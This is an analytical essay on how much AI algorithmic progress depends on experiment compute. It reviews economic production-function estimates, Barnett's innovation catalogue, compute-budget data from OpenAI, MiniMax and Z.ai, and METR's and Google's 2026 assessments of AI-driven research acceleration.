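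Benchmark results after 2023 depend heavily on what the benchmark tests. Han, Liu and Sun (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, found that the best open models' ability per parameter doubled about every 3.3 months on five widely used benchmarks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found almost no such trend in factual recall across 100 open models. Accuracy for a given model size rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, indistinguishable from zero, while the earlier trend implied about 15. Targeted training data would produce this pattern, because it can teach a small model to answer typical test questions without increasing the number of facts it can store. But both studies measure gains per parameter, and a small model can also improve because its developer trained it for longer, using more compute.

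If better data explains most of the recent progress, the payoff effect is weaker than the reconstruction implies. A larger training run would not by itself improve the data, and might reduce the benefit of filtering it. The discovery effect could remain, since developers use compute to generate synthetic text and to test which data works. Epoch AI's essay concludes that data and scale dependence both matter, but that neither fully explains the numbers. For example, Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their analysis and still found a sixfold rate.

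### Did efficiency speed up when compute did?

If growth in compute drives algorithmic progress, efficiency should improve faster when compute grows faster. Late 2022 looks like a natural time to test this, because ChatGPT's release set off a rush to buy chips.

Chip purchases accelerated in 2023. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth in the compute used for individual training runs changed much less. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling about every six months since the start of deep learning, which is fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates about fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. The payoff effect therefore predicts little change in late 2022. The discovery effect predicts an acceleration if experiment compute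 grew faster in 2023. It probably did, although many of the new chips went to serving users.

Measured efficiency gains appear to have accelerated, from 2.7-fold a year in the 2012–2023 data to 3.5-fold or more in newer estimates, but the estimates are not directly comparable. The older one uses loss on text and covers only pretraining, while the newer ones use benchmark scores and include post-training. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress in their own data changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, and their data end too early to test for a change in 2022.

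The best single series that spans the period is a capability index that rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI warns that values from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so the index can't reliably show whether progress also accelerated in late 2022. Ho, Denain and colleagues found the same break on their own scale, where the yearly rise went from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of artificial datasets that had none, but METR's measurements of task length independently show a speed-up of about 40 percent in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

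Ho, Denain and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of efficiency gains before and after the break in April 2024. On their average estimate, a fivefold increase in compute adds 0.27 units of capability. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, efficiency added the remaining 0.08 units a year before the break and 0.42 units a year after it, equivalent to yearly efficiency gains of about 1.6-fold and 12-fold. Using the separate Llama generations instead gives before-and-after gains ranging from 1.2-fold and 6-fold to 3.8-fold and 62-fold. The size of the gains is therefore very uncertain, but efficiency improves faster after the break in every case.

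The payoff effect can't explain that acceleration, since the growth of training runs did not speed up. The discovery effect fits somewhat better, if the chips that companies bought in 2023 led to discoveries a year or so later. But it fits the following years less well, because yearly growth in chip sales slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold while the capability index kept rising steadily, from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Chip sales are only a loose guide to experiment compute at the leading companies, though. A single discovery may also explain much of the acceleration, which roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.

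The clearest case of progress without larger training runs comes from 2025. Epoch AI's essay notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. A rise of that size would take about 28 times as much training compute with an unchanged recipe. Part of the improvement depends on compute that the training total leaves out, since a reasoning model does more arithmetic each time it answers.

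xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. Larger runs were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for that year's gains. According to Epoch AI's essay, better data explains the gains more easily than scale-dependent innovations do. Although training compute was flat, the compute used for experiments was not necessarily flat. Transformer quotes the researcher Josh You, who says the large companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes.

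## Statistical estimates of how much research depends on experiment compute

A company that spends heavily on experiments might have made the same discoveries with fewer experiments and more careful thought. Economists study this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For AI research, the inputs are researchers and experiment compute, and the output is innovations.

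### A ceiling on what extra researchers can do

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the growth of algorithm quality $A$ as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is research labour, and $F$ combines the two into research effort. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall speed. If $\phi$ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for waste when many people work in parallel. The equation covers only the discovery effect. Whitfill and Wu mention that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, but they do not model that kind of scale dependence.

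The task-length forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes the extreme case, in which research effort depends on compute alone. If compute grows at a steady rate $g$ and $\phi$ is below 1, the growth rate of algorithm quality settles at $\lambda g/(1-\phi)$, so it falls in proportion when compute growth slows. They chose this assumption partly because it is simple.

With both inputs in the formula, the result depends on how well one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures this. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about $\sigma$ percent more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The usual formula keeps $\sigma$ constant:

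$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, known as the Cobb-Douglas form.

If $\sigma$ is below 1, the powers inside the brackets are negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. Effort then approaches a ceiling of $\gamma^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}K$, which it cannot exceed without more compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates this ceiling for several elasticities, weighting labour and compute equally. The table below includes those ceilings and the effect of a fivefold cut in compute under the same formula (with $\lambda = 1$).

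| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest pace possible with today's compute | Slowdown if compute falls fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | No limit | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | No limit | 2.2-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times today's | 2.3-fold |
| 0.83 | 32 times today's | 2.4-fold |
| 0.71 | 6 times today's | 2.5-fold |
| 0.50 | 2 times today's | 3.0-fold |
| 0 | Today's pace | 5-fold |

The ceiling varies enormously with $\sigma$, which matters a great deal if AI systems come to supply almost unlimited research labour. The discovery effect depends on the last column, which varies much less unless $\sigma$ is close to zero. The weight on compute, $\gamma$, matters at least as much as $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 1$, a fivefold cut in compute slows research 1.4-fold if $\gamma$ is 0.2 and 3.1-fold if it is 0.7.

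Estimates of $\sigma$ from the rest of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and a well-known one for American manufacturing is 0.7. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research. Most of the estimates cover short periods, and those covering longer periods tend to find more substitution, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. The estimates also count workers without allowing for differences in ability. Researchers can also save compute by running smaller trials or stopping bad ones early, options that a factory manager lacks. Forethought's best guess is between 0.83 and 1, but this is a judgement about what researchers could do, based partly on conversations with them.

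### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from AI companies themselves. They collected yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Their method uses the companies' choices, so it doesn't require any measure of innovation. If a company buys its research effort as cheaply as possible, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

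where $w$ is the cost of an employee and $r$ is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of compute per employee against relative prices, both in logarithms, is the elasticity.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. As chips became cheaper relative to staff, the companies increased their compute per employee enough that compute's share of their spending rose.

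Whitfill and Wu then changed what counts as an input. A trial that was informative when the largest models were the size of GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. They replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

$T$ is the compute the company uses to train models, and $x$ reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller trials. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is good enough, $x$ is 1,000. In this version, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

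A hypothetical company shows how one set of accounts can give both answers. Its pay stays level while the price of compute falls tenfold. Its research compute and its largest training run both grow a thousandfold, and its staff grows tenfold. Compute per employee therefore rises a hundredfold in response to a tenfold fall in price, which implies an elasticity of 2. But a full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much, and the company can run only a tenth as many per employee. A hundredfold rise in price reduces the quantity only tenfold, which implies an elasticity of 0.5.

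With the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for each estimate, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and up to about 0.7 for frontier experiments. Each interval excludes the other version's conclusion, so better sampling would not settle the disagreement.

They point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the elasticity. It did, which is evidence against that version. Strong complementarity with raw compute is also hard to reconcile with how companies spend their research budgets. Suppose $\sigma$ were 0.71, compute and labour once mattered equally, and compute had since grown a millionfold while labour grew a hundredfold. Compute would now be so plentiful relative to labour that a sensible company would spend less than 3 percent of its research budget on it.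 Companies spend heavily on compute, so anyone who believes in a strong compute bottleneck needs something like the frontier-experiment version.

That version has a serious data problem, however, because Whitfill and Wu had no history of research compute. They instead applied one ratio to every company in every year, based on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. An error in this ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, which suggests that the ratio depends heavily on which compute is counted as research and which as training.

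The fixed ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Because research compute is set at a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (the model explains 98 percent of the variation) offers little reassurance. An elasticity near zero means only that headcount hardly moved with relative prices once training compute was held fixed, which is weak evidence that researchers cannot replace experiments.

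The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. There are fewer than 30 yearly observations. Prices may also respond to the companies' own decisions. For example, a laboratory that has just raised money may bid up salaries and buy chips in the same year, which would look as if higher pay had led it to buy more compute.

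### Whether experiments have to keep up with the frontier

The choice between the two versions depends on whether research needs trials close in size to the largest training runs. Forethought argues it doesn't. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it apparently did not. Researchers may instead have learned to extrapolate from trials that use an ever smaller fraction of a full run's compute, which would correspond to a rising $x$ in Whitfill and Wu's formula.

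Josephson, who worked on the attempt to sort innovations by compute dependence, replied that "small" experiments now use much more compute than they used to. A trial on a few hundred H100 chips is small next to GPT-4's training run but would have been enormous a few years earlier. Leading laboratories may therefore be able to detect scale-dependent innovations without running experiments near full size.

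Estimates of the compute that researchers used to develop known innovations support part of each argument. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the models trained in the original paper. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of arithmetic to test, the total per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.86 to 3.38.

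Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. Training runs for notable models grew about fourfold a year, faster than even the top of Barnett's interval. At those rates, the compute behind a typical innovation rose more than 600-fold between 2017 and 2024 but fell about 25-fold as a share of a large training run. Experiments did grow, as Josephson's reply requires, but these figures fit an absolute minimum size for useful trials better than a minimum set as a fixed fraction of the largest run.

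The absence of a slowdown is also weaker evidence than it seems. The number of researchers rose during the same years, which could have made up for scarcer experiments. The payoff effect of larger training runs could also have hidden a slowdown. A worldwide fall in the number of near-frontier experiments may not have affected the leading companies, because their share of the world's compute grew.

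### How many innovations would have survived a cap

Barnett also asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible to develop under a limit on compute. Either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out about half. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

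The original transformer paper used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at full speed could do that much computation in about 11 hours. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer has the largest benefit of any innovation in the historical record, and its benefit grows fastest with scale. An innovation can therefore take little compute to discover and still be worth most to the companies with the biggest training runs.

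The proportion that survives a cap falls sharply over time, though. Barnett's catalogue gives the figures for a cap of $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, close to GPT-2's training compute:

| Date of the innovation | Number in the catalogue | Number developed with less than the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 22 | 17 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. This may reflect how much compute their developers had more than how much they needed, since seven of the eight came from DeepSeek or Meta, which both train large models. The original work on the Chinchilla rule used far more compute than its main result required. Barnett puts that work at about $10^{23}$ FLOP, but later researchers reproduced the result with a tiny fraction of that.

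A quarter of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic to test because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Many of these still required a lot of hardware. One method for splitting a model among chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, and a researcher with eight chips could not have checked that it worked. For such innovations, the size of the cluster matters more than the total number of operations.

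Barnett lists several reasons why the innovations took more compute to develop than estimated. The papers leave out most failed attempts, the earlier research they built on and the later work that confirmed the methods at scale. The catalogue also excludes innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. But researchers with little compute would have run smaller trials and perhaps looked for different innovations. The figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that uses a non-negligible amount of compute will take about $10^{24}$ FLOP, and Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress.

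### Greenblatt's rule of thumb

Some forecasters skip the estimation and choose exponents by judgement. Kwa (2026) uses a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of AI research and development is roughly

$$\text{pace} \propto (\text{labour speed})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute})^{0.45}$$

The model uses the Cobb-Douglas form, so adding labour can raise research output without limit even if compute is fixed. Labour is measured by how fast each researcher works, not by the number of researchers. Doubling everyone's speed raises output more than doubling the staff, because some steps must be done in sequence.

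If a company loses four-fifths of its experiment compute and its researchers work as before, research slows by a factor of $5^{0.45}$, or 2.06. The researchers would have to work 3.7 times as fast to make up the loss. Tripling compute speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa says that compute is currently tripling every year, which would make it a large source of growth in research effort even if labour stayed the same.

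The halving is the immediate effect. When $\phi$ is below 1 in Whitfill and Wu's equation, the long-run pace depends on how fast effort grows, so a company whose compute was cut once and then grew at its old rate would gradually return to its old pace. A company whose compute stopped growing would keep slowing down unless its labour input grew fast enough to compensate. A compute race could therefore raise the pace for as long as it kept compute growing faster, but a single burst of extra buying would raise it only temporarily.

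Budgets offer another way to choose the exponent, because in a Cobb-Douglas model with competitive markets, compute's share of research spending equals its exponent. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that this share is between 59 and 75 percent at a leading laboratory, and use an exponent of 0.67. With that value, a fivefold cut in compute would slow research 2.9-fold.

The two exponents may be closer than they look, because a company can usually add research labour only by hiring more people, not by making each one faster. Suppose doubling the staff helps only as much as making everyone 1.4 times as fast. The exponent on headcount is then about half of Greenblatt's 0.55, and a company minimising its costs would spend 62 percent of its research budget on compute, which is within Ho and Whitfill's range. This agreement depends on the assumed penalty for parallel work, which nobody has measured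 well in AI research.

Barnett's counts suggest a much weaker dependence. Raising the cap from $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to the level of the most compute-intensive innovation, nearly 200 times higher, increases the number of innovations only from 21 to 36, or 1.7-fold. Greenblatt's exponent would give an elevenfold rise in pace for the same increase in compute. But Barnett's cap applies to each innovation separately, while Greenblatt's exponent applies to a company's whole budget, which also covers failed and concurrent projects. Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer.

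None of these exponents comes from observing how a change in compute budget affects research. Greenblatt's are rough judgements, and the AI Futures Project set the corresponding number in its model by polling AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill's assumes that companies buy the right mix of inputs in a competitive market, but Nvidia sells most of the chips, and companies might also buy chips to impress investors or to serve future customers. The range from 0.45 to 0.67 therefore reflects opinions about plausible values, and the true exponent could lie outside it.

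### Experiments that could improve the estimates

Ho and Whitfill have proposed giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing the innovations they produce. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the company data, which is that the best-funded laboratories also tend to attract the strongest researchers. They also suggest testing systematically whether methods discovered in small training runs keep working in larger ones. If most do, a shortage of large runs matters less. The most informative comparison would need a training run at frontier scale, which few organisations can afford.

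A short trial that assigns compute budgets at random could still overstate the dependence on compute. Researchers used to having many chips might do badly in their first month with few, then learn to use them more efficiently. The trial could also understate the dependence if researchers with small budgets rely on results that better-equipped colleagues have already published.

Barnett recommends asking researchers how much compute they used on failed experiments, in order to scale up the compute figures in published papers to realistic totals. Barnett also proposes pairing the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain, to estimate the return on experiment compute. For a scale-dependent innovation, that return would depend on the size of the training run in which a company used it.

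METR has measured part of the labour cost of progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, where each further 1 percent improvement takes very roughly 2,500 dollars of human work. Its broader method compares how performance rises with spending for people and for AI agents, and has to account for experiment compute as well as labour and the cost of running the agents. Repeating the measurement with equally skilled teams on different chip budgets would directly show how many hours of work an extra hour of compute can replace, at least for a 124-million-parameter model.

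## What laboratories report about experiment compute

Nobody has published a trial like that from inside a leading company, where experiments are far larger than the speedrun's. Companies have instead disclosed parts of their spending, a few researchers have described what slows them down, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators examine internal data.

### Where the research money goes

OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024. To check whether that was unusual, Denain and Wu used filings from two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and reported their R&D compute spending. They estimated how much of it went to final runs by converting the computation used to train each released model into dollars, using a price of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour and a range of guesses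 about chip utilization.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

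OpenAI's final runs cost 15 to 18 times as much as those of the other two companies, but it spent 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. Comparing only the published training runs therefore understates how much more OpenAI can explore.

The Chinese figures are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 percent, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside providers for compute, so it leaves out any research on the company's own servers.

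"Everything else" also includes synthetic data and models that the companies never released, so it is an upper limit on experiment compute. Even a large share is only an average, so it doesn't measure what the last dollar added. OpenAI evidently thought it worth spending nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final runs, but it might have lost little by spending seven.

### What researchers say slows them down

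Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees considered a scenario in which research labour suddenly increased to 900 times its usual level, because each employee had 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

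Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that compute was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of experiments. Their guesses for the overall pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal rate. If every doubling of labour sped up research by the same percentage, those guesses would imply a speedup of 7 to 36 percent per doubling.

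They disagreed about how much clever researchers could get out of a fixed supply of chips. Some expected large gains from designing experiments better, stopping failing ones early and avoiding those based on confused questions. Others thought that good researchers already choose their experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do.

Forethought's interviewees said that small experiments mainly require coding time, so cheap AI labour would produce many more of them. More small experiments help only if their results carry over to large models, and one researcher gave an example where they might not. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory with only enough compute for models of GPT-2's size might have dropped it.

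Alex Paino of OpenAI has described the opposite problem, in which ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Laboratories need larger trials to catch either kind of mistake, and they try to need fewer of them. Anthropic has a team for this purpose, called Science of Scaling. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, which reports a conversation with the team's leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the team's job as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

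The five interviewees were a small and probably unrepresentative sample, recruited through the interviewers' own networks. They were answering a question about a hypothetical company, before AI agents could do much of a researcher's coding. But one of them predicted that if AI made labour abundant and left compute as the bottleneck, a company would use its new labour to get more compute. That prediction is relevant to what happened at Anthropic two years later.

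### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them calling their access unprecedented. It covered measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed around fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

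METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information before publication, redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the two things an outsider would most want when judging the role of experiment compute. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

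The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Progress in the earlier period was already fast, because almost all of that period came after the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024.

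When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

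METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. The reasoning behind the 80 percent figure is redacted. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and Lorica (2026) reports the same conclusion in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That conclusion also makes the payoff effect an unlikely cause. METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Neither METR statement specifies how fast Anthropic's experiment compute had been growing.

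### Did experiment compute accelerate too?

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably did give research more compute. When AI makes researchers faster, they produce more ideas worth testing, so each extra chip becomes more valuable and the company has a reason to give research more chips.

Tadepalli puts numbers on this with Greenblatt's rule, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive. If the company can get more compute at the same price, it will keep adding chips until research compute has also risen by a factor of $K$. Progress then speeds up by

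$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of the gain comes from extra labour and 45 percent from extra compute. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI labour and 36 percent to experiment compute, leaving 20 percent for everything else. These shares appear in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

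Tadepalli and METR may not disagree. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so it's fair to credit AI with both. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. But the 44 percent figure is more useful for estimating what would happen if compute were scarcer. On Tadepalli's split, Anthropic would have sped up about 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold if its experiment compute had stayed on its old trend.

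The largest assumption is that each extra unit of research compute costs the same. A company gets more research compute by buying chips in a tight market or by taking them from training and from paying customers, so each further chip probably costs more than the last. If so, the company adds less compute, and AI labour accounts for a larger share of their joint effect. Tadepalli calculates that this share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold every time research compute doubles. Even then, if other factors still explain a fifth of the whole acceleration, AI labour would account for only 64 percent of it.

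Anthropic may also have been slow to reassign its chips. For this delay to bring AI's share up to 80 percent, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, since allocating compute is one of the main decisions such a company makes.

The exponents are also guesses, but changing them doesn't necessarily raise AI labour's share. With the compute exponent of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill derived from research budgets, the same calculation attributes only 26 percent of the acceleration to AI labour and 54 percent to compute.

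All of this is reasoning about what Anthropic should have done and doesn't show what it did. The best public figure for its compute is a total that does not separate research from serving users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, up from 433 million in all of 2023, and gives the growth rate as fourfold a year.

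A rough calculation shows how fast research compute would have had to grow for Tadepalli's argument to hold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of capabilities progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. For AI and the compute it attracted to supply 80 percent of that, each would have to be a little over double what its old trend would have produced. If research compute had been growing fourfold a year, as total spending had, it would have had to grow eight- to tenfold in the past year.

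That is possible, because a growth rate averaged over almost three years can hide a recent jump. But Anthropic also needed the same chips to serve customers. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than its spending on compute. Unless it was earning far more per chip, serving customers must have taken a growing share of its compute.

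Cotra instead assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend. With labour and compute about equally important, researchers' speed must then rise by the square of the improvement in algorithms, a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to around 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds them up about 12-fold. If research compute had also risen 12-fold above its trend, Tadepalli's model would predict progress 12 times as fast, and nobody has measured progress close to that rate. So either the staff overestimate their speed-up or compute grew much less than labour did. If compute grew much less, AI would deserve a larger share of the credit for progress, and researchers would now have more ideas than they can test.

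Tadepalli quotes an Anthropic researcher who says they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and Barlark reports that another describes trying ten ideas at once to see what works. METR says it sees no significant bottleneck in experiment compute, but this need not contradict the researchers' accounts. Tadepalli's interpretation is that compute will not hold Anthropic back because Anthropic can buy more of it.

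The dispute also affects how Anthropic's safety policy applies. According to Cotra, the policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is crossed when progress is twice as fast as before and there is a plausible case that automated research is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If extra experiment compute explains more than a third of the acceleration, it is harder to judge whether automated research is the cause.

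### Google's own assessment

Google DeepMind assessed itself in the same month and came to a different conclusion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

The two results are compatible, since METR's figure for all developers together would be lower if Anthropic had sped up and some of its rivals had not. The results also make it harder to argue that plentiful compute is enough, because Google designs its own AI chips and is not short of them. But the discovery effect depends on how fast experiment compute grows, and Google hasn't published that growth rate either.

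Argon's improvement over Google's earlier models doesn't necessarily mean that research has become faster. Argon scored 53 on an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, 23 points above Google's previous model of the same class and 12 points above the best of its smaller Flash models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) notes that Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above the Flash class. Some of the jump may therefore come from comparing a big model with small ones, or from combining several months of research in a single release.

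By the end of November, DeepMind's new head was giving another explanation. *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", DeepTech深科技, 2026) attributes the recovery to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. This is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless the help came very recently or the October assessment used a demanding definition of "significant". DeepMind's head also had a reason to give the more exciting explanation, since the laboratory was recovering from a poor year. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory.

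### Laboratories with fewer chips

The best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, although Greenblatt's rule implies that laboratories with few chips should fall steadily behind. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai put together. Under the rule, a company with a tenth of the experiment compute and equally good researchers would innovate 2.8 times more slowly.

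DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a laboratory using less compute to train a model of similar ability. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market after American export controls. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of broadly similar ability released a few months earlier.

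Almost all of that elevenfold difference comes from architecture. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token, while Llama 3.1 405B is dense and uses all 405 billion. Both were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the training computation differs by a factor of 11 to 12. Because this is close to elevenfold, the two companies' chips must have done about the same amount of useful work per hour.

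That saving is close to what experiments on mixture-of-experts models suggest. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 12 for a model with a similar share of active experts at DeepSeek-V3's budget, though that budget is more than 100 times larger than that of the run they used to check the formula. If the formula holds, DeepSeek's saving comes partly from the scale of its training run, and a laboratory with only $10^{20}$ FLOP would have saved much less with the same design.

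The comparison reveals little about experiment compute, because DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and trials. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, the total would be between 12 and 29 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's recent innovations in Barnett's catalogue also show that it had enough compute for serious trials.

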